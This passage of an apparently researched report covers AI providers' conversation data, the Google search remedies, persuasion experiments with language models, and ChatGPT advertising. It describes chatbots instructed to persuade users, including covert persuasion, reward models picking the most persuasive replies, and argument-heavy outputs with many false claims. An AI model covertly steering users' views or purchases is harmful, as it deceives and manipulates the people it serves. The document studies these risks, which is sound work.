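Judge Amit Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued its *Final Judgment* (2025) in December. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban payments for default placement, but he limited such deals to one year. He also ordered Google to share data with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies. To qualify, a company must meet privacy and security standards and have a plan to compete in search.

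These competitors will get a list of the pages in Google's index, with details such as when Google last visited each one. At least twice, they will also get the user data behind two of Google's systems, Glue and RankEmbed. PPC Land's *Google ordered to share Glue data system in landmark antitrust ruling* explains that Glue uses what the court called a "super query log" of searches and of how people interacted with the results. RankEmbed helps to rank results. Google does not have to share its algorithms or its advertising data. It must also supply ready-made search results for up to 40% of a competitor's US queries in the first year, and for a falling share over the next four years.

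In 2006, AOL gave search logs to outsiders without adequate protection. The judgment requires the plaintiffs to set privacy safeguards, in consultation with a technical committee, before Google shares any user data. Strong safeguards could make the data less useful, so the judgment ties any limit on the number of disclosures to how useful the data remain.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies won't meaningfully address the conduct at the center of the case, because Google can keep paying for defaults. Google objects that the remedies go too far. The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Google asked to postpone the data sharing during its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once rivals such as OpenAI had them. Mehta refused in May because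 the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026) added that Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data.

The two sides were still negotiating terms for the technical committee's staff in August, according to a status report from the US Department of Justice (2026). Once the privacy safeguards are set, Google has up to six months to implement them, so its rivals have probably not received any user data yet. Both sides have appealed, the government because it still wants a ban on payments. They jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

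It is uncertain whether conversation logs could protect an AI provider in the same way. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loop is weaker in generative AI. A click on a search result is a simple signal that a ranking system can use directly, while a conversation is complex and harder to turn into such a signal. Many competitors had also matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by the fall of 2024. Because answers are costly to produce, providers charge for them, which gives newcomers a chance to compete on price.

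The argument about price applies better to businesses than to consumers, since fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. Asoni and colleagues accept that the loop could return if providers rely more on private data to personalize their products, and ChatGPT's memory has expanded since they wrote the paper. Three of the four authors have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on antitrust, and Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the research.

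### The three kinds of data side by side

| | Search | Social media | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service observes | Queries, clicks, time spent on results | Posts, likes, contacts, time spent on each item | Full questions, drafts, corrections, reactions to each answer |
| Whether users state their reasons | Rarely | Sometimes, with an audience in mind | Often, though not always candidly |
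| Whether it can ask follow-up questions | Mainly by suggesting other searches | Mainly through occasional surveys | Yes, in any reply |
| Who writes what the user reads | Mostly other websites | Mostly other users and advertisers | The provider's model |
| How it links sessions | Account, cookie or device | Account, often under a real name | Account, and memory that shapes later answers |
| How easily users can leave | Easily, but most keep the default | With difficulty, because their friends are there | Easily at first, less so as memory builds up |

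Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, similarly compare social media feeds with chatbots. In both, a service observes what someone does, draws conclusions, adapts what it presents, and observes the response. They suggest that a chatbot may tighten this loop because it can write something new instead of choosing among existing posts, and can respond to goals and fears that users put into words. A chatbot may also remember those goals and fears in the next session, and one assistant can connect what a person says about work, relationships and shopping. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate, and haven't measured whether chatbots influence people more than feeds do.

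Conversation data reveals much more about people's reasons than search or social media data does. If the woman with the resignation letter had used only a search engine, it might have recorded that she looked up notice periods and the cost of health insurance. A social network might have recorded that she visited the profiles of former colleagues. Either company could guess that she was thinking of leaving, but wouldn't know that she suspected she was only angry with one manager, which is what someone would need to know to change her mind.

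Follow-up questions may matter even more. When someone abandoned a page, Google had to guess why from what they did next. A chatbot can ask what was wrong with its last answer, and people have a reason to reply, because a good reply gets them better help. As Li and colleagues point out, users then disclose information as part of the feedback loop rather than before it. A provider could in principle fill gaps in a user's profile by having its model ask about their income, for example. There is no public evidence that any major provider has done this, and such questions would be hard to distinguish from ordinary helpful ones.

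A model can answer the exact objection a hesitant buyer has just typed, while a feed can only show the buyer a post or an advertisement that someone has already prepared. Experiments with AI persuasion have begun to measure how much difference this makes. Tailored answers also make influence harder for outsiders to see, because often only the user and the provider see them, whereas many people can inspect a public post. The users in Facebook's mood experiment learned of it because the researchers published their study.

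Linked sessions made it possible to find Thelma Arnold, but a chatbot's memory has a more immediate use, because the model can use a worry the user mentioned last month when it gives advice today. Search and social media companies, however, can often follow a person well beyond their own services, because many other websites carry their advertising and measurement tools. An AI provider mostly knows what happens in its own app, apart from additions such as OpenAI's Computer History.

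People can switch search engines in seconds, but the court found that they rarely do. Leaving a social network means losing touch with people who stay. Chatbot users don't have that problem, and Asoni and colleagues found that businesses often use several AI providers at once. But a user who leaves gives up an assistant that already has information about her circumstances. She may be able to export her records, as the people in Dash and colleagues' study did, though another company's model may not use them as well. Defaults could also affect which chatbot people use. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, Mehta wrote that the remedies were as much about keeping Google's dominance from carrying over into generative AI as about search itself. His limits on default deals therefore cover Google's AI products as well.

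### The case for continuity

There is also a good argument that conversation data is only the latest stage of a familiar practice, since people were typing symptoms, debts and suspicions about their spouses into search boxes long before 2022. The plaintiffs' filing *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market* quotes an internal Google document that traces the company's "magic" to a "two-way dialogue with users". Clicks are a crude form of reply, but Google has received an enormous number of them.

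The older companies also know more about what people do. Conversation logs often end before the user makes a decision. If the woman with the resignation letter does resign, Google could see that her phone no longer goes to the office, provided she has left location history on, and Microsoft could see a new job on her LinkedIn profile. People's actions are often better evidence of what they want than the reasons they give, and a company with both can check one against the other.

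Several of these companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, now also run AI assistants. Google's search engine writes answers and takes follow-up questions, so some of its search logs are becoming conversation logs. These companies can combine conversation data with the data they already have, as far as their own policies and the law allow.

OpenAI and Anthropic started without that history, so they depend more on what users tell them. The Google judgment could narrow the gap. If the order survives the appeal and OpenAI qualifies, OpenAI will receive data on what people searched for and which results they chose. The license will let it use the data only for a search engine, search advertising or an AI product such as ChatGPT.

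## Whether knowing how people reason makes them easier to persuade

A provider that wanted the woman with the resignation letter to stay in her job would have three advantages over a stranger. It has a record of her doubts, including her suspicion that she is only angry with one manager. It has records of many other people deciding whether to resign, and could learn from them which arguments usually make people hesitate. And she has asked it a question, so its answer reaches her while she is still deciding.

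An AI provider can have three advantages in persuading a user: its stored notes about her, what it has learned from other users, and the fact that she asks it for advice. Providers have all three at once, so it is hard to tell which one makes her easier to persuade. The answer affects what would protect her, because turning off memory would remove only the notes.

### Witness and Stranger

Two more imaginary providers help separate these advantages. Witness has a record of everything the woman has ever typed but can't reply to her. Stranger can talk with her for as long as she likes, but it starts each conversation knowing nothing about her.

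Witness can act only through someone else. It could write a letter for her employer to send, aimed at her specific doubts, but if she thinks of an objection while reading it, Witness can't answer. Stranger doesn't know why she wants to leave, so it has to ask. If she is willing to talk and mentions the manager, Stranger learns within two minutes the fact that made Witness's record valuable, so starting without that record is a smaller handicap than it seems.

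An AI that has never talked with a user before might still have learned from thousands of conversations with other people which replies tend to change minds, without remembering who took part in them.

Researchers could test separately how much a model's persuasiveness depends on knowing the individual, knowing how people in general reason, and being able to reply. If a model that doesn't know a person becomes more persuasive after receiving a note about them from a model that does, the gain comes from knowing the individual. If it becomes more persuasive after training on other people's conversations, the gain comes from patterns across the population. If researchers replace the conversation with a written message, any drop in persuasiveness shows how much being able to reply contributed.

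### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) made all three comparisons. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about political positions from a list of 707, on subjects such as immigration, healthcare and taxation.

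Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and wrote a short explanation of their view. A model then argued for the position over two to ten exchanges, which took nine minutes on average, and the participant rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

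| What the researchers changed | Advantage it tests | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | Being the one who answers | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| The same change, GPT-4.5 | Being the one who answers | 6.9 | 3.60 |
| Information about the participant | Knowing the individual | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Reward model, open models | Lessons from other people | 7.3 | 2.32 |
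| Reward model, commercial models | Lessons from other people | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instruction to argue with facts | None of the three | 8.3 | 2.29 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using information about the participant. In the simplest, the model received the participant's first rating and written explanation. The other two added nine facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how much the issue mattered to them. In one of these, the team trained models on conversations that included this information; in the other, it trained a second model to choose replies that suited the information.

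Across all the methods, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. With so many participants, the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a twentieth of what the models achieved without personalization.

### How a model learns what moves people

A reward model scores possible answers, in this case by how far each is expected to change the person's opinion. To train one, the team used 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o, with ratings from before and after each conversation that showed how far the person's opinion had changed. The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict that change.

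In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at every turn, or 20 in the last of the three studies. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply. The reward model could score replies from the conversation alone, without a profile of the participant.

The reward model helped most with open models, which anyone can download and modify. With it, a small version of Meta's Llama moved people about 9 points instead of about 6, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the reward model made no difference in one study and added 0.80 points in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the dozen replies these models write tend to be similar, which leaves the reward model little to choose from. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because theirs chose only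 among replies written under the same instructions.

The team also tried fine-tuning, or further training, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations so that the models could imitate what had worked. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made a small Llama model more persuasive, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. However, the fine-tuned model was compared with a version that had just been trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write such texts, so it may have had more room to improve. It is still unclear which kind of training best captures what persuades people.

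These results support the idea that a provider could gain more from population patterns than from profiles. But for the models that providers sell, the reward model added 0.63 points and personalization added 0.43, and these gains are too close to rank with confidence.

It is also unclear how much a provider's logs would help. OpenAI holds far more than 56,283 conversations, but its users don't rate their opinions before and after each one. To train this kind of reward model, OpenAI would have to ask users for those ratings or guess from later messages whether they had changed their minds. The researchers got the ratings by paying people on a survey platform, and they trained their reward model through a service that OpenAI sells to developers. A political party with a research budget could do the same, but a provider has the advantage of already having users on whom it can test different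 replies.

There is no public evidence that any major provider has trained a reward model to change its users' political opinions. But providers routinely train reward models to predict which answers people will like, and many of the same techniques would work for persuasion.

### Why a fast answer is hard to resist

The team compared eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and asking about their views before arguing. A plain instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It required no data about anyone, and it increased persuasion almost as much as the reward model did for open models. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

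Many of the additional claims were wrong. The team had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, and its accuracy scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Adding the reward model to open models lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

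The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the team told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of true ones. Even so, people still receive the false claims. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

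A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), set newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

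When the team then made the AI write short messages at human speed, it lost its entire lead over the debaters, who had by then been coached. This suggests the AI's advantage came mostly from how much relevant material it could present before people lost interest. Older evidence was less favorable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies from before June 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders.

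Whoever answers a question also decides which facts to mention. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot instructed to persuade led 61% of people to choose a sponsored product, nearly three times the share who did so when search results merely displayed such products. People may also be less guarded because they expect an assistant to be neutral. The main result of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) is that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, so a provider would be more persuasive if it hid its aims.

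### Why a profile added so little

A profile helps a persuader only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose there are two arguments for a new tax, one about schools and one about hospitals. The schools argument moves half the population 10 points and the hospitals argument moves them 6, while for the other half the numbers are reversed. A persuader who uses one argument on everyone moves people 8 points on average. A persuader who knows which half each person belongs to moves them 10, so the profile adds 2 points. If the schools argument worked better on everyone, the profile would add nothing.

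The gain of 0.43 points suggests either that people differ little in which arguments persuade them, or that the information the models received didn't reveal the differences. Hackenburg and colleagues lean toward the first explanation. New and relevant facts seem to shift most people's views in the same direction, whatever their age or party.

Like Stranger, the model without a profile in this comparison learned about its listener during the conversation. If someone objected that the tax would hurt small shops, the model could address that concern. The profile could add only what the person didn't reveal over several exchanges.

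Some psychologists think these experiments used the wrong information. An earlier study had found no gain from tailoring political messages to demographic facts. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued in response that tailoring a message to someone's age or party does little if the person doesn't care much about those traits. They expect better results from personality or moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their study did not prove that personalization can't work, and pointed out that they had called their result a possible lower bound.

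This objection applies less strongly to the 2025 study, whose participants explained in their own words why they held their views. The models received these explanations, which are a small sample of the reasoning people share with chatbots, and having them made little difference. Still, a few sentences written for a survey are very different from three years of conversations, which might show that someone trusts official statistics, changes her mind slowly, and gives in when she feels guilty.

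A provider could also use profiles to decide whom to persuade and when, which may be more valuable than tailoring the message. These experiments didn't test that use. The researchers chose each topic and moment at random, so the profile could affect only what the model said. The woman with the resignation letter was probably easier to influence on Wednesday, when she was listing her doubts, than on Friday, when she had a draft. Witness could have told an employer which day to call. No experiment described here measures how much such timing helps.

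### GPT-4 against human debaters

The best-known evidence for personalization seems to contradict all this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of bringing the participant closer to its side than a human opponent without it.

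Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, the odds that GPT-4 did better would be 1 to 1. An 81.2% increase makes them 1.81 to 1, so GPT-4 would do better in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

This comparison uses a human as the baseline, so it mixes the effect of personal information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Isolating the effect of personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to GPT-4 without them. Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. Salvi's team also made it, and originally reported that the personalized version was significantly better.

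That was a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that the gap was not statistically significant. Their best estimate is that personal information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from a 2.9% drop to a 127.6% increase, so the information may have helped a great deal or not at all. That means the personalized version would beat the plain one in about 60% of untied contests, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%.

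The two studies are compatible, because the smaller one couldn't measure the effect precisely and the larger one found that it was small. Their settings also differed. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left no room for the long lists of facts that work best. Personal details might matter more when a persuader can say only a little.

The choice of comparison has also misled other researchers. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant got personalized answers. A later analysis found that personalization was the most effective strategy. But in a fourth experiment, where some participants got unpersonalized answers, there was no significant difference between the groups.

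### When personal details backfire

Witness can write a letter but can't reply. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested similar one-way messages in two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants read short social media posts asking for donations to charity. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to the opposite kind of person. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

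Personalization helped in one experiment, and in the other, posts aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse. The sums were tiny, so the study is weak evidence about larger gifts, but the harm from a mismatch matters to anyone who relies on inferred profiles. Zaman and Garimella's model mistook half the women for men. A persuader that used its guesses would often aim messages at the wrong kind of person, and might do better with no profile.

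Using correct details about a person can also hinder persuasion. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about an invented city planning a flood barrier, and experts who wanted to set money aside for its risks. After each person decided whether to approve the money, an assistant running on GPT-5.4 argued against the experts. It always used the same arguments, but for some people it explained them through their job or hobby and told them so. In some conversations it also used a warm tone, with praise and emojis.

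The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive, and using both made it only about as persuasive as the plain version. Tailoring may have hurt because an analogy from someone's hobby takes up space without adding evidence. The tailoring was also clumsy, and a provider that has stored a lot about a user could draw on it without mentioning it. But Yazan and colleagues also found that most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to any version of the assistant, so it didn't need tailoring or warmth to change their minds.

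The clearest gain in persuasion from personal data in 2026 came from a very small study. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets argue with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers kept the sensing secret the first time and told participants about it before the second. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with this data and in 12 of 46 without it.

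This result might mean that a chatbot can exploit signals that people never put into words. But the chatbot received the data together with instructions to infer the person's state of mind and adapt its tone, and in the other conversations it had neither. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could be persuasive even if it misread everyone's feelings. To isolate the effect of the data, a larger study would need to give some people a chatbot with the same instructions but someone else's heartbeat data.

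### Weeks of conversation and years of records

Most of these experiments involve one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. People use real assistants for months, and may come to trust them. The closest test of such prolonged use is *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026). In it, 992 people talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

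One group's model was much like Stranger and kept nothing from one day to the next. A second group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations. The third group's model received a description of the person drawn from a long survey on their life, habits and personality. Over the five days, repeated use did more than personalization to change how competent and useful participants found the model and how close they felt to it. Personalization made some difference to how people shared information and sought advice.

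If familiarity builds trust, even a provider whose assistant has no memory could gain influence from daily use. The trial gives only indirect support for this. Everyone in it used a model for five days, so the only evidence on repetition is the difference between earlier and later days, and some of that difference could come from participants getting used to the study. The trial also didn't test political persuasion, since the models gave advice on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. Google sells personalized assistants, so it has an interest in the results.

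A longer trial of political persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret persuasion had little effect on participants' political views.

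This is the best evidence so far on what a provider could achieve by slanting an everyday assistant. According to the paper, a likely reason for the result is that ordinary use may offer few openings for persuasion. This fits Zu's finding that few chatbot conversations are political. The result doesn't cover a provider that raises political subjects itself, and it may not apply to decisions that people repeatedly bring to a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job.

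No published trial appears to have given a model years of chats from the person it was trying to persuade. The closest substitute is a prediction study using Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, collected what these people had written elsewhere on Reddit, an average of 784 posts and comments for each opinion. They trained a system to search this history for relevant passages and write a short profile, which another model used to predict which replies would change the person's mind.

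The profiles helped some models more than others. Given one reply that had changed the person's mind and one that hadn't, a large Llama model scored the successful one higher 65% of the time without a profile and 68% with one. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with a profile. Profiles that summarized a person's history without focusing on the topic were generally less useful, and sometimes worse than none.

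Three percentage points is a small gain from hundreds of posts, although Reddit comments may reveal less than private conversations do. Park and colleagues predicted whether replies that people had already written would succeed, so they didn't test whether a model with the profile could write a more persuasive one. Everyone on the forum had also invited others to change their mind.

*MERIT* (2026) describes an agent designed to persuade the same person over several years. It stores what they have discussed, how much the person trusts it, which strategies have worked, and what the person has conceded. A provider with several years of logs already has much of the information needed for such a record. It is still unknown whether such a record would make a real person easier to persuade.

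### Why opinion points are not votes

An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale can occur when nobody changes sides, when everybody does, or when 10% of people do. Suppose 100 people each rate a policy at 20, and a conversation with a model raises every rating to 30. The average rises by 10 points, but everyone still opposes the policy. If they had all started at 45 and ended at 55, the average would rise by the same amount and everyone would have changed sides. The average would also rise by 10 points if ten people went from complete opposition to complete support and nobody else moved.

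In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human. These people had just heard one side of an argument about one policy. In an election they would also hear the other side, and many would vote for their usual party despite disagreeing with it on that policy.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. That is a lasting change for a nine-minute conversation, but a 9-point shift would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

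Few people would have such a conversation without being paid, as the participants were. Suppose that 4% of a provider's users did, and that each moved 10 points. The average across all users would rise by 0.4 points, of which about 0.16 would remain a month later. A shift that small could still matter in a close contest, particularly if one company caused it across a whole country and nobody else could see it happening.

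AI can change what people do as well as what they say. In the 2026 experiments, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) argues that it can change political behavior too. But the donation result may not carry over to voting, because people can donate within seconds of the conversation and an election may be months away.

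Facebook's voting banner led 39 more people in every 10,000 to vote, an increase of 0.39 percentage points. Hackenburg's personalization moved the average participant 0.43 points along a scale, so the two figures can't be compared directly. To find out how many votes a conversation changes, researchers would have to assign conversations at random before an election and learn how people voted. Public records would show them only who turned out.

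## Selling advertisers access to users' intentions

A provider can profit from what it knows about users without persuading anyone itself. Advertisers pay in large part to know whom to approach and when, which the persuasion experiments didn't test. A career coach would gain little from advertising to someone who is happy at work, but the same advertisement might win a client if the woman with the resignation letter saw it on Wednesday, while she was listing her doubts.

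### From attention to intention

*Beware the Intention Economy*, a December 2024 paper by Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge, gives the name "intention economy" to a market for signals of what people intend to do. In the attention economy, advertisers buy space where people will see it, such as a slot on a web page or next month's billboard. In an intention economy, they could also buy the chance to influence a decision before someone makes it. Chaudhary and Penn imagine an assistant that recalls a user's complaint about overwork and offers to book a film it and the user had discussed. Advertisers would bid for the chance to shape that offer.

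They expected language models to draw out people's plans in conversation, then use details such as a person's vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery to steer that person toward whatever a bidder had paid for. They also thought models could change what people want to want. In the film example, the assistant would affect both whether a tired person thinks of going out and which film she picks.

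In 2024, "Beware the Intention Economy" called the market for users' intentions "more aspiration than reality". The University of Cambridge's summary of the paper lists early signs of such a market, including OpenAI's 2023 request for data that expresses human intention and Apple's tools for predicting what a phone's owner will do next. These signs are thin evidence of a plan to sell intentions, because any useful assistant has to work out what its user is trying to do.

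The economist Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), was only partly persuaded that the idea was new, and pointed out that Vance Packard had described the manipulation of consumers' desires in 1957. Search advertising is an even closer precedent. Someone who types "divorce lawyer" has revealed an intention, and Google has sold advertisements on such searches for more than twenty years. Conversations with AI also give access to intentions that users haven't settled on yet, and to their reasons for and against them.

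### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that they appeared at first only to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no advertisements, nor do the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. In April, OpenAI extended the advertisements to people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

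OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and memory, and the advertisements the user has clicked or hidden. Someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Users can turn off personalization, stop OpenAI from using past chats and memory to choose advertisements, and delete their advertising data. Free users can also refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

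In October, OpenAI described how ChatGPT selects advertisements. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings and looks for ads that are close in meaning, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model trained for the task also reads the chat and suggests ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the system interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction among advertisers. If the woman first asks about notice periods and later about living on savings, such a system can connect the two messages, even if she doesn't say in either that she wants to leave her job.

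This advertising system runs separately from the one that writes answers, so a fault in it can't delay a reply. The separation also makes it easier for OpenAI to keep advertisers from influencing the answers, though it doesn't prove that the company does.

OpenAI does not show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It also keeps advertisements away from conversations on sensitive or regulated topics. Its examples of these topics are health, mental health and politics, and do not include work. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists looking for a job among the things people come to ChatGPT to do, under the heading "Where decisions take shape".

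Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an advertisement. OpenAI says advertisers have no access to users' chats, chat history, memories or personal details. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more measurement tools and partnerships with attribution firms, which try to determine whether an advertisement led to a sale.

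Since September, OpenAI has also been testing Sponsored Agents. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, a person who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The advertiser can then use the agent to answer the person's objections, rather than relying only on a picture and a few words.

| What Chaudhary and Penn described in 2024 | Where it stood in late 2026 |
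|---|---|
| Advertisers bid to reach people who are deciding | Happening in ChatGPT |
| Past conversations help to select the offer | Happening, unless the user turns it off |
| The assistant steers the user toward the bidder's goal | OpenAI rules this out for ChatGPT's answers, but is testing Sponsored Agents |
| Advertisers bid on decisions a person has yet to face | No public evidence |
| Political organizations buy influence over voters' intentions | OpenAI keeps advertisements away from political conversations |

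### Purchases, partners and revenue

OpenAI's US privacy policy of April 30, 2026 formalized several of its advertising practices. PPC Land (2026), an online marketing trade publication, identified two important additions. OpenAI may now receive information from advertisers and data partners, including what users buy from those advertisers, to measure and improve its advertising. It may also share limited data with "select marketing partners" to promote its own products on other companies' sites. OpenAI says in the policy that it doesn't "sell" personal data, but acknowledges that some state laws class this sharing as targeted advertising. Users can opt out of the sharing.

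The purchase data may matter more in the long run because it can show what the user eventually decided, which conversation logs often don't. If a retailer reports that a user bought a tent two days after asking about camping, OpenAI has a record of both the user's deliberation and the purchase. With enough such pairs, it could learn which kinds of conversation come before a purchase. The policy gives measurement and improvement as the purpose but doesn't specify which categories of purchase data OpenAI receives, so outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI has done.

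ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers to date and put the number of countries at 89, though The Information counted 83.

OpenAI's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million within six weeks of launch, and $1 billion by the end of August. PPC Land reported internal targets of $2.4 billion for 2026 and $11 billion in later years. Even if OpenAI had earned revenue at the August rate, about $83 million a month, from February to August, it would have needed about $450 million a month for the rest of the year to meet the 2026 target. Being that far behind gives OpenAI a strong incentive to show more advertisements, or more effective ones.

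It is less clear how much advertisers value access to undecided people. OpenAI first charged $60 per thousand views. Nine weeks later, it was accepting as little as $25 and lowering its minimum spend to attract smaller customers. In November it was still looking for buyers. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers can now bid through two outside firms' software, while OpenAI's own system keeps control.

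Criteo, an advertising company that works with OpenAI, found that across 500 US retailers, visitors who came from chatbots bought something about 1.5 times as often as visitors from other sources. This could mean that chatbots reach people at a valuable moment for advertisers, but it could equally mean that people who click through from a chatbot had already decided to buy, in which case an advertisement would add little.

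### Selling the placement and keeping the conversation

When OpenAI announced its plans in January, it promised to "never sell your data to advertisers". A company could keep that promise and still earn money from its knowledge of users' conversations, as an invented example can show.

Suppose one user in 500 is thinking of resigning this week, and a career coach wants to reach 1,000 of them. If she can't target them, she has to show her advertisement to 500,000 people, which costs $2,500 at $5 per thousand views. OpenAI can instead show it only in conversations about leaving a job. The coach then needs only 1,000 views, for which she pays $60 at the launch price of $60 per thousand. OpenAI earns twelve times as much per view, and the coach saves $2,440.

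Afterwards OpenAI tells the coach that 1,000 people saw the advertisement and 20 clicked on it. She has not received any names or any part of anyone's conversation, so OpenAI has kept its promise. But the placement was worth $60 per thousand views only because OpenAI's software had read the conversations and picked out the right ones. Search engines and social networks make money from their records in the same way. Selling the records themselves would be bad business, because the coach could then find her clients without paying again.

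Advertisers can still learn some things about individuals. When the woman with the resignation letter clicks the coach's advertisement about quitting, the coach can tell that the visitor is one of a small group OpenAI matched to it. If she books a session, the coach can also link her name to that match. An advertiser learns more from a click when the matching is narrower. OpenAI says it will have safeguards against narrow targeting, but its announcement gives no minimum audience size.

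### Meta's different boundary

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI, typed or spoken, to choose advertisements on its social networks. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that the plan excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive topics, including health, political views and sexual orientation.

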